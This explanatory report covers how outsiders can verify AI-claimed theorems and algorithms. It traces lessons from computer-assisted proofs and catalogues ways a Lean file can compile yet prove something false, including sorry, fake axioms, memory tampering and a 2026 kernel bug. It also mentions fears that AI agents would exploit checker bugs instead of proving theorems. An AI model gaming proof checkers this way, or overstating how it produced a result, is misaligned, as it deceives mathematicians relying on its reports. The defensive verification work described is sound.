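# Verifying AI discoveries in mathematics and algorithms when the developer withholds the proof, the code or the model

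## What a claimed discovery consists of, and which parts can be withheld

AI systems now prove theorems and find algorithms that mathematicians had sought for decades. The company that builds the system announces the result and decides what to publish with it, which may be a full proof, a computer-checkable proof, the code, a record of how the system worked, or nothing. Companies often withhold the system itself, so outsiders have to judge the announcement from what the company releases.

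OpenAI's short notice of 21 September 2026, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, shows that a developer can announce several results together but release proofs for only some of them. The notice credited an internal model, which OpenAI's staff can use but outsiders cannot, with solving the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also credited the model with resolving more than 100 other long-standing open problems. Readers could check the fluid-flow result because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had come out thirteen days earlier with a written proof and a computer-checkable one. For the other results, they had only OpenAI's claim. Nine mathematicians who had agreed to advise on the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), published their own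 notice that day, which carefully attributed the claim to the company by describing results that OpenAI "report have been produced by their internal model". The papers came out about two weeks later, but the model was not released.

### Theorems, proofs and algorithms

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A proof is an argument that starts from accepted facts and reaches the statement by steps, each of which follows from what came before. Until someone proves a statement, it is a conjecture, and whether it holds is an open problem.

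A proof can be very short, like Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so every finite list must be missing a prime. Research proofs are the same kind of argument, but they can run to hundreds of pages and rely on hundreds of earlier theorems.

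An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can follow. It is correct if it gives the right answer on every input it is meant to handle, so a claim that it is correct is a theorem that needs a proof. Its running time is the number of steps it takes, as a function of the size of the input, n. Finding duplicates in a list of n names by comparing every pair takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million names. Sorting the list first, so that duplicates end up side by side, takes on the order of n log n steps, or about 20 million. Computer scientists write these running times as O(n²) and O(n log n), where the O means "at most some constant times this, once n is large".

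The notation hides the constant factor, so an algorithm with a better formula can be slower on every input anyone will ever give it. OpenAI's October 2026 release included an algorithm for the Fourier transform (the computation that splits a signal into its frequencies) whose formula has log n raised to a power just below 1, where the classic method has log n itself. On a billion data points, ignoring constants, that saves less than one step in a billion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, did not expect anyone to deploy it soon, and thought that people who harp on this misunderstand mathematical progress. He is surely right about the mathematics, but a reader who sees the word "faster" in an announcement needs to know whether it refers to the formula or to measured running time.

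### How mathematicians check a proof

Mathematicians write proofs for each other in prose and skip the steps that a specialist can fill in. A journal sends the paper to referees who specialize in the same area, and they read the argument, ask about the gaps and advise the editor whether to publish. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes the norm that authors understand their own argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Mathematicians who make major advances also travel to give talks and answer colleagues' questions.

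Acceptance of a proof is partly social, and it can come too early. Andrew Wiles worked for seven years on Fermat's last theorem, the claim that the cubes of two positive whole numbers never add up to another cube, and that the same holds for all higher powers. He presented a proof in lectures at Cambridge in 1993, and newspapers reported that he had succeeded. As Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* recounts, a reviewer then found a serious flaw, which took another year to repair. The system worked in that case because a competent reader had the full text and could question Wiles about it.

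AI-written proofs strain this arrangement. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly, but that AI's arguments look convincing whether or not they are right. Melanie Matchett Wood, a member of the advisory group, complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that usually no human will take responsibility for the output. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at ten research-level test problems and concedes that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

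Another way to check a proof is with a proof assistant, which combines a programming language for mathematics with a program that checks proofs written in it. The author, human or AI, states the theorem in this language and writes a formal proof, in far more detail than is usual in a journal. The program then accepts or rejects each step. Most formal proofs of AI results use an assistant named Lean. A formal proof that passes removes nearly all doubt about errors in the reasoning, but only for the theorem as stated in Lean. A person still has to confirm that this is the theorem that was announced. A formal proof also doesn't explain anything. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 wanted formal proof to supplement existing practice, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

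### Four claims in one announcement

Suppose a developer announces, "Working alone, our internal model has discovered a new algorithm that finds the shortest route through any road network, 40% faster than the best existing program."

That sentence contains four claims. The truth claim is that the algorithm is correct, meaning that it finds the shortest route through every network. For a theorem, the truth claim is that the theorem holds. The performance claim is that the algorithm beats the best rival by 40%. The novelty claim is that nobody already knew the method or its main ideas. The provenance claim is that this model produced the result as described, without human help. A provenance claim may also cover what the work cost.

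Any one of these can hold while the other three fail:

- The algorithm always finds the shortest route. But it is slower than the best rival on ordinary maps, its central idea appeared in a paper from 1998, and an engineer suggested that idea to the model.
- The program really is 40% faster. It gets there with a well-known shortcut that a member of staff put in by hand, and on some rare networks the shortcut gives a route that is slightly too long.
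- Nobody had thought of the method before. It came from one of the company's own researchers, it runs slowly, and it fails on networks with one-way streets.
- The model did work alone, exactly as the company described. What it produced was a textbook method with a bug in it, and no speed advantage.

Real announcements are seldom as bad as that, but they often support some of their claims better than others. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from a model that the company had not yet released. Each came with a manuscript, a Lean proof and the model's narration of its own thinking. This is strong evidence that the results are true, but a Lean proof cannot show whether the ideas are new or how often the model failed on other problems. On novelty, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results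 used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly, and OpenAI changed its wording about how little progress others had made. On provenance, OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without finding a solution.

It can be hard to tell whether a result is new, even when everybody acts in good faith. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems that Paul Erdős posed. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved". Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of those had been solved years earlier and that the list was out of date. A model that "solves an open problem" may therefore have solved one that was listed as open but had already been solved.

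### What a developer could hand over

Here, an artifact is anything a claim depends on that the developer could hand over for checking. Each kind of artifact helps verify some of the four claims and is nearly useless for others.

| Artifact | What it is | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof | The argument in ordinary mathematical prose | Truth, once experts have read it; novelty, since readers can compare its ideas with the literature |
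| Formal proof | The argument in a language such as Lean | Truth of the formal statement |
| Code | The program that runs the algorithm, or that does the computing inside a proof | Performance, if outsiders can time it on inputs of their own; correctness on the inputs they try |
| Output data | The object that the search turned up, such as a counterexample or a table of numbers | Truth, where a direct check of the object settles the matter |
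| Prompts and reasoning records | What people typed in, and what the model wrote on the way to the answer | Provenance, above all how much humans contributed |
| Attempt count | The number of problems or runs tried, failures included | Provenance: how often the model succeeds |
| The model | The system itself, open to outside use | Provenance, if outsiders can get it to find the result again |

Developers rarely release all of these parts. For the release of 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists papers, Lean versions of many of the proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, an estimate of computing effort and statistics on attempted problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* and counted 722 papers on 372 problems, with a complete Lean proof for 42% of the results and the prompts for only ten.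 The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and made headway on roughly one in eleven. They also objected that the "reasoning traces" were compressed summaries. The release was generous by the standards of September, but it still gave much more evidence that the results were true than evidence of how they were produced.

Strong evidence for one part of a discovery does not make up for missing evidence for another essential part. In many modern proofs, a prose argument reduces a statement about infinitely many cases to a finite list, which a computer then works through. The information theorists Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose grading the argument and the computation separately. If nobody has checked the reduction, the theorem remains provisional even when the computation has a flawless certificate (data that lets anyone easily confirm its answer).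 They also distinguish a step's origin from its verification. When a human expert checks a key step that a model supplied, the step becomes more trustworthy, but its origin is still the model.

### Checking without repeating the search

In a laboratory science, the report of an experiment is a claim that something happened. Other laboratories test the claim by repeating the experiment, which requires the materials and the method. If a company announced a new compound but withheld both the compound and the method for making it, other chemists could do very little to check the claim.

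Mathematics is different because the evidence for a theorem is the proof itself. Nobody needs to know how Euclid hit on the idea of multiplying the primes together and adding 1. The argument is there to read, and it either works or it doesn't. Checking is also usually far cheaper than finding. To split 8,051 into two smaller factors by hand takes a fair amount of trial and error, while to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. (Whether every problem with easily checked answers also has easily found ones is the P versus NP question, the most famous open problem in computer science.)

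A developer can therefore keep its model secret and still let others check whether the claimed result is true. OpenAI did this with Navier–Stokes. It released the proof but not the model, and Lean's check of a proof does not depend on who wrote it. The research group Epoch AI used the same principle for a benchmark, its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, which consists of unsolved questions for which a program can automatically verify a proposed solution. The pilot set leans towards combinatorics and number theory because Epoch AI found most of the suitable problems there. In other areas of mathematics, an answer is often a long argument, with no single object to test.

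Long arguments take a long time to check even when everything is public. One paper in the October release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (which govern how the primes are spaced), runs to 199 pages. Its formal statement takes nine lines, by Leech and colleagues' count. A reader who trusts Lean can study those nine lines and the definitions behind them, and let Lean check the proof. Without the Lean file, a reader would need a specialist to spend many weeks on the paper. Publishing the formal proof therefore lets far more people check the result in practice, although the paper alone would be enough in principle.

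None of this helps when the proof is missing, as it was for the hundred results in September. It also does not apply to all four claims. To check novelty, outsiders compare the result with the literature, which requires the written proof but not the model. A measured running time is an ordinary experimental result, and repeating the measurement requires the code and a comparable machine. Provenance is the hardest to verify, because it concerns an event inside the company and a correct proof looks the same whoever found it.

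The first round of First Proof, the ten-problem challenge that OpenAI attempted in February 2026, left outsiders with this puzzle. In the organisers' tests, the best public models proved two of the ten statements, and volunteers who linked several models together proved one more. Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* lists the possible explanations: better unreleased models, better software around the models, or undisclosed help from human mathematicians. Readers could not tell from the proofs, right or wrong, which explanation was correct. Google did publish an account of its method.

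## What earlier computer-assisted proofs taught mathematicians

From the 1970s on, mathematicians had to judge some proofs that depended on calculations too long for any person to follow. They lacked part of what they needed for an ordinary check, even though nobody was hiding anything from them.

### The four colour theorem

Four colours are enough for any flat map if regions that share a border must have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of this in 1879, and mathematicians believed it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found an error in it.

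Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, announced a new proof in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. It could not contain a region with only three neighbours, because merging that region into a neighbour would give a smaller map, which could be coloured with four colours. When the region was put back, its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving the fourth free for it. A patch of map that allows this kind of argument is called reducible, and the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain one. Appel and Haken listed 1,834 patches and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that every patch on the list is reducible, so no map needs five colours. They proved that one of the patches must appear largely by hand, in hundreds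 of pages of cases, and used a computer for more than a thousand hours to show that the patches are reducible.

Sceptics could read the method behind the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had to write their own program to confirm the computer's part. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected on principle in 1979. He argued that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof from beginning to end, and that anyone who accepted this one was relying on something closer to an experiment.

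One reply is to appeal to David Hilbert's definition of a proof from about a century ago, which *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) sets out. Under this definition, a proof is a list of formal statements, of any length, in which each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. But Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish a proof written strictly in that form, and Appel and Haken certainly didn't.

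The best-known mistake in Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem was in the part they had worked out by hand, although critics worried mostly about the computer. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked about 40% of that part for his master's thesis and found a significant error. Appel and Haken fixed it, and in 1989 they published a corrected version of the proof as a book of more than 700 pages. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas later set out to check the proof, gave up, and built a simpler one along the same lines. Their 1997 version needed only 633 patches of map, and they released the programs for others to run.

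In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in the proof assistant now called Rocq, covering both the argument and the computation. Most specialists had accepted the theorem long before, but it took 29 years from the announcement of the original proof to produce one that required trusting almost nothing beyond the proof assistant itself.

### The Kepler conjecture

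In 1998 Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof that no packing of equal balls is denser than the grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of space. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the original proof as a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. The text reduced the problem to a finite one. The programs listed the several thousand local arrangements that might do better than the pyramid and proved bounds showing that none does.

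The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof, but they could not certify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy to continue.

The *Annals* editors considered printing a disclaimer but settled on a compromise, in which the *Annals* published a shortened account of the proof in 2005 and a specialist journal printed the whole proof the following year. The editors also issued a general statement on computer-assisted proofs, which *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), a critical retrospective, cites. Under this policy, referees check the human part of a proof in the traditional way. They don't have to read the computer part line by line, but they look at how the authors guarded against rounding errors, bugs and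 hardware faults.

That was a realistic view of what referees can do. It also meant the journal could publish a theorem after checking that its computations followed good practice, but not that they were correct.

Hales wanted more than 99% certainty that his proof was correct, so in January 2003, while the paper was still waiting to appear, he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. He expected it to take about twenty person-years. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes how a 2009 conference in Hanoi turned the project into a large international collaboration. The team finished in August 2014, sixteen years after Hales first announced his proof.

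An ordinary processor can check the main formal statement in about five hours. That statement reduces the conjecture to three claims that need heavy computation, and checking one of these, a large collection of inequalities, took thousands more processor hours. The work is also split between two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, so someone has to confirm that the statement proved in one matches the statement assumed in the other.

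### Searches that find nothing

Anyone can check the result of a successful search by examining the object it found, but when a search finds nothing, readers have only the word of the people who ran it that they looked everywhere and that their program worked.

By 1989, Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz had used computers to search for a projective plane of order ten. Such a plane has 111 points and 111 lines, with eleven points on each line. Any two points share exactly one line, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Mathematicians had shown that the plane would have to contain at least one of four kinds of pattern. Computer searches through the 1970s and 1980s ruled out these patterns one by one. The last search took more than 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer and found no plane.

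Lam called the outcome an experimental result, not a proof in the traditional sense, and estimated that a machine of that kind would probably have made two or three undetected errors during the run. He thought it very unlikely that they mattered. A real plane would have shown up from many different starting points, so random faults would have had to make the search miss it repeatedly. This is a good argument against hardware faults, but it is much weaker against a bug in the program, which could make the search miss the plane every time.

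Another researcher repeated the search in 2011 with separate code and also found no plane. *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) used a different method and confirmed that no such plane exists, but it also uncovered consistency issues in both earlier searches. The two independent programs had agreed on the answer, although neither had a fully sound record to support it.

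In the new method, Bright and colleagues translated the problem into conditions on true-or-false variables and gave these to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. When none does, the solver can output a certificate, a chain of steps showing why. Suppose the conditions are "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". The first two force A to be true. The third then makes B true and the fourth makes it false, so no choice of values meets all four. The steps in a real certificate are about this simple, but the chain is far longer. A small separate program can check each step, so readers don't have to trust the solver.

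Certificates do not show that the problem was translated into logic correctly. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), which handles one of the four patterns, produced about a terabyte of certificates but left for later a formal derivation of the solver's conditions from the definition of a projective plane. If somebody had mistyped a condition, the certificates would correctly prove a statement about the wrong object.

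The best-known certificate of this kind is much bigger. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. It is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. The certificate for the first result is tiny, a list of 7,824 colours that anybody can test. Proving the second meant ruling out 2^7825 colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. The three researchers used symmetry and logical shortcuts to cut this down to about a million cases, and ran 800 processors for two days.

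The resulting proof filled about 200 terabytes and nobody will ever read it, so by Tymoczko's standard it is far worse than the four colour proof. But others could regenerate the whole proof from a released 68-gigabyte compressed version and check every step. Within about two years another team had confirmed the result in a proof assistant, including the translation of the problem into logic. People complained, fairly, that the proof gave no hint of why 7,825 is the limit, but there was no long dispute about whether the theorem was true.

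### A public proof that experts did not accept

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed himself, and claimed that it proved the abc conjecture. He withheld nothing that a journal would normally ask for.

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 9 = 13, these primes are 2, 3 and 13, so d is 78, far larger than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, they are only 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is smaller than c. According to the conjecture, cases like the second are rare. More exactly, for every ε above zero, only finitely many triples have c greater than d^(1+ε).

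Mochizuki's papers were long, full of new terms and dependent on years of his earlier work. Three months after they appeared, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a claimant has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work out the argument for themselves.

*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) outlines the argument. The theory joins two copies of a number system by a map that raises numbers to the N-th power. This map preserves multiplication, since (xy)^N = x^N·y^N, but not addition. It also multiplies a measure of size, the height h, by N. The theory is supposed to show that the height nevertheless stays the same up to a small error e. If so, N·h is at most h + e, so h is at most e/(N−1). The conjecture needs a bound of this sort.

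The proof then depends on whether the two heights can legitimately be compared, which is disputed. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing the proof in Kyoto in March 2018 and left convinced that it fails at this step, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki replied that they had treated objects as identical that his theory keeps distinct. A journal run by his institute published the papers in 2021 after a long refereeing process, but this produced no consensus. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argued that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix's argument against it is wrong, and that Joshi's own work supplies what is missing. Mochizuki and Scholze both disagree with Joshi, according to the mathematical physicist Peter Woit in *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*.

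Formalization has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. Project LANA (2026), an international group that includes Lean experts and a close colleague of Mochizuki, has held a series of week-long meetings on the disputed step. Its members had difficulty establishing that two ways of constructing an object give the same result, and they could not find a complete proof of this in the papers. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of two calculations of a volume, which the papers do not clearly show to be "tautologically equivalent". As of July 2026 the group was still suspending judgment because it could not tell whether the gap was real or its members had failed to understand something.

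Mochizuki's group has also written Lean code for the end of the argument. In April 2026 he described it as skeletal and not yet ready for the public, and he values Lean here more for communicating the argument than for checking it. Project LANA's members welcomed the code but found that it still contained many black boxes, so it is not a complete formal proof.

The mathematician Timothy Chow, commenting on Woit's post, thought that a complete Lean proof of abc would settle the main controversy at once. The lack of one doesn't settle it, because Mochizuki could blame the people doing the formalizing, and no proof assistant can show that someone who claims to have a proof is bluffing. At most, a proof assistant could be used to disprove abc, and hardly anyone expects it to be false.

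### Which lessons carry over to AI results

Chow's point applies to a developer that announces a theorem but withholds the proof. Outsiders can refute the announcement only if the theorem is false, so their failure to refute it is very weak evidence that the proof is correct. O'Neil's rule is a sensible response, and it should apply to a company at least as strictly as to a university professor.

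Lam's search programs produced no certificate in 1989, so outsiders were in the same position as if one had been withheld. Running the search again turned out to be a poor substitute. A certificate or a formal proof is therefore more useful for checking whether a claim is true than access to the model that found the result, because two runs of a model can share a mistake, just as two search programs can both have flaws.

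The step that connects the theorem to the computation needs at least as much attention as the computation. The four colour proof had a serious error in the part done by hand, and the certificates for Lam's problem depend on a translation that they do not check. Tian and Narayanan's proposal to grade the argument and the computation separately resembles the division the *Annals* made, though they ask for much more on the computing side.

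Other parts of this history apply less well to AI discoveries, because in every case known people had devised the method and could answer questions about it. Appel and Haken could repair the error Schmidt found in their proof, and Hales worked on Flyspeck for more than a decade to remove the 1% of doubt his referees still had. A proof can also fail to win acceptance when the answers are unsatisfactory. Joshi (2024), in *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report*, says the case against Mochizuki was widely accepted partly because Mochizuki and his circle could not give satisfactory answers or examples.

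No researcher can check every result that new work depends on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. They have no such basis for trusting a company's internal model, and outsiders cannot query it. The company's staff can answer questions about its proof only as far as they understand the proof themselves.

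The earlier computer-assisted proofs also don't show how to check claims about how a result was produced. Nobody doubted that Appel and Haken had used a computer in the way they described, and there was no need to know how many other conjectures they had tried first.

The effort needed for formal proof has changed the most. Flyspeck took more than eleven years. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem in Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, described this as the end of a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges. Bailey's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the written proof, roughly 129 pages long, had taken months to verify. Hales had good reason to publish first and formalize later, but that reason is much weaker for a developer whose model can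 write Lean.

Human checking has not sped up in the same way. Twelve referees could not finish checking one paper in four years. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers at once. It soon withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code. Many of the other papers did, but AI-written Lean code needs its own tests before anyone relies on it. Five weeks after the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

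## What a machine-checked proof certifies

Developers who announce a theorem now often add that Lean has checked the proof. How much assurance this gives depends on what Lean checked, and a two-line file is enough to illustrate what can go wrong.

### From a Lean file to a verdict

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It means that for every whole number n there is some k with n + n = 2 × k, so doubling a whole number gives an even number. The rest is the proof. It uses n as k and cites `Nat.two_mul`, the theorem in Lean's library that 2 × n = n + n. The `.symm` swaps the two sides of that equation.

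Lean expands this into a proof term, a version of the argument with every step and symbol written out. The kernel, the small program that checks the proof, then works out what the term proves. It looks up `Nat.two_mul`, applies it to n to get 2 × n = n + n, and reverses that to get n + n = 2 × n. It also substitutes the proposed n for k in the statement. This gives the same equation, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had proposed n + 1, the statement would have required n + n = 2 × (n + 1), which the cited theorem doesn't prove, and Lean would have reported an error.

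Lean's logic treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is much like checking that a program doesn't add a number to a word. Most mathematicians think of set theory as their foundation, but Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that they can translate set theory into this kind of type theory. They can also translate a version of the type theory back into set theory with some added axioms about very large infinite sets.

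People rarely write the proof term for a long proof by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that try to construct the term. A bug in a tactic doesn't make the proof unsafe, because the kernel checks the term the tactic produces.

The proof of `Nat.two_mul` cites earlier facts, whose proofs cite still earlier ones, down to definitions and to axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib, the shared library that most Lean proofs build on, has nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count and needs only three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any collection that has one. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a construction groups them together.

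The kernel therefore certifies a narrow claim. According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), it shows that one particular formal statement follows from the declared logic, axioms and dependencies.

### How a file can compile and prove less than it seems to

A file compiles if Lean processes all of it without an error, and the editor then shows two blue check marks beside the theorem. This is enough for mathematicians working on their own proofs, but *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide in the Lean Language Reference, sets a higher standard for files from strangers. It separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the reader, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class.

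The guide's rule is sensible, even if it may sound harsh, because a reader who has only the file can't tell how its author behaved. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people feared AI agents would look for a bug in the kernel instead of doing the hard work of a proof, but that he has not yet seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to.

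The simplest gap is `sorry`, which an author can write in place of a proof. Lean prints a warning and continues. A second theorem that relies on the unfinished one still gets its blue check marks. An author can also declare a false axiom, such as "2 + 2 = 5", and prove anything from it.

In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built six small misleading files, all of which compile, to see which checks would catch them. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one seems to prove that 1 is prime.

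| What the file does | List of axioms | Running the kernel again | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom | Shows the new axiom | Accepts | The list of axioms |
| Writes `sorry` for the proof | Shows `sorryAx` | Accepts | The list of axioms, and a warning |
| Uses a number system whose only number is 0 | Nothing unusual | Accepts | Reading the statement |
| Gives "+" a different meaning | Nothing unusual | Accepts | Reading the definitions |
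| Defines "prime" so that 1 counts | Nothing unusual | Accepts | Reading the definitions |
| Switches off the kernel's check | Nothing unusual | Rejects | Running the kernel again |

The three files whose problems only a reader can catch contain valid proofs. In a system where 0 is the only number, 2 + 2 and 5 are both 0, so the theorem that they are equal is true, but it isn't about ordinary arithmetic.

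Another shortcut, `native_decide`, has honest uses, because some proofs need a long calculation that the kernel can do only slowly. Lean compiles the calculation into an ordinary program and runs it. If the answer is "true", Lean adds an axiom asserting that answer, as its documentation explains, and the kernel never checks the calculation. The reader therefore has to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, along with any library code that replaces a slow definition with a fast one. If the two versions ever give different answers, an author can use the mismatch to prove something false.

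The most deceptive method is to tamper with Lean's memory while it runs. A Lean file can contain programs that send data straight to the kernel, bypassing the usual checks. The Zulip Chat Archive, where Lean's users discuss such problems, includes a fake proof of Fermat's last theorem that works this way. It creates a corrupted number that is neither above 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor at most that. This is a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's last theorem. The list of axioms shows only `propext`, and the fake still passes when a standard tool runs the stored proof through the kernel again.

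### The tests that catch them

Typing `#print axioms` after a theorem lists every axiom it depends on, directly or indirectly. This catches `sorry`, added axioms and `native_decide`. According to the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), each use of `native_decide` has appeared in the list under its own name since early 2026, so a reader can find where it occurs. The technology company noze reports in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that it searched the ten main files of OpenAI's August release and found no `sorry`, added axioms or `native_decide`.

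The list of axioms can also change even if the proof stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem that lists two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0, because the newer library proves the same fact differently. The extra axiom is one of the standard three, so it is harmless. But a reader whose list differs from the developer's should check the version before suspecting a trick.

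Running the stored proof through the kernel again catches files that skipped the check the first time. But building someone's Lean code means running their programs, and the second check doesn't help if those programs have already compromised the computer. Lean's *Comparator* is designed for this situation. The reader writes the theorem in their own file, using only definitions they trust, and leaves the proof blank. Comparator builds the developer's files in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it runs that data through the kernel and checks that the theorem proved is exactly the one in the reader's file.

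This catches a redefined "+", because the reader's file still has the ordinary one. It also catches the corrupted number in the fake Fermat proof, because the corruption is lost when the proof is written out and read back. The reader still has to trust the sandbox, Comparator itself, Lean's logic and their own version of the statement. If Comparator uses only the official kernel, they have to trust that kernel too.

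Other kernels reduce the last of these risks. Chris Bailey wrote one called nanoda in a different programming language, Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean. Since version 4.35.0, released in October 2026, Lean has come with four extra kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all.

### Four questions about an AI-written file

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London turned these precautions into four questions in his Xena post of 12 November 2026. He asks whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether the proof depends on a bug in the kernel. He recommends Comparator and the `--paranoid` option for the last two. The first has to be answered by a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics.

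Many of the papers in OpenAI's October release had not yet undergone these tests. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Some files prove only an intermediate result, and his impression was that OpenAI had published before all the formal proofs were ready. He had no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail, and pointed out that anyone could run them.

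### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any whole number above zero eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Kumar's disproof was wrong, even though the file contained no `sorry` and both the official kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it.

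Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains what had gone wrong.

The mistake was in how the kernel handled types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type for each of these. If no part of the original type used a parameter, the kernel dropped that parameter during this step and never checked it. An author could supply a meaningless expression as the parameter and use it to prove "False", and from that, any theorem.

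An ordinary Lean file could not do this by accident, because the part of Lean that reads the author's text also checks the parameter. The author had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. But *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the release notes for the fix, acknowledges that the trick worked even against Comparator. This made it more serious than a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Lean's developers had fixed six days earlier. Hulin's bug required hostile code to run alongside the kernel, which Comparator prevents.

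nanoda did check the neglected parameter, but the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug of its own. The file placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the spot that the official kernel ignored. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda already had a fix, about a week before the kernel bug came to light. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of its design.

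Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thought the episode undermined the case for a second checker. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura had examples of such errors. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in security to find several more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

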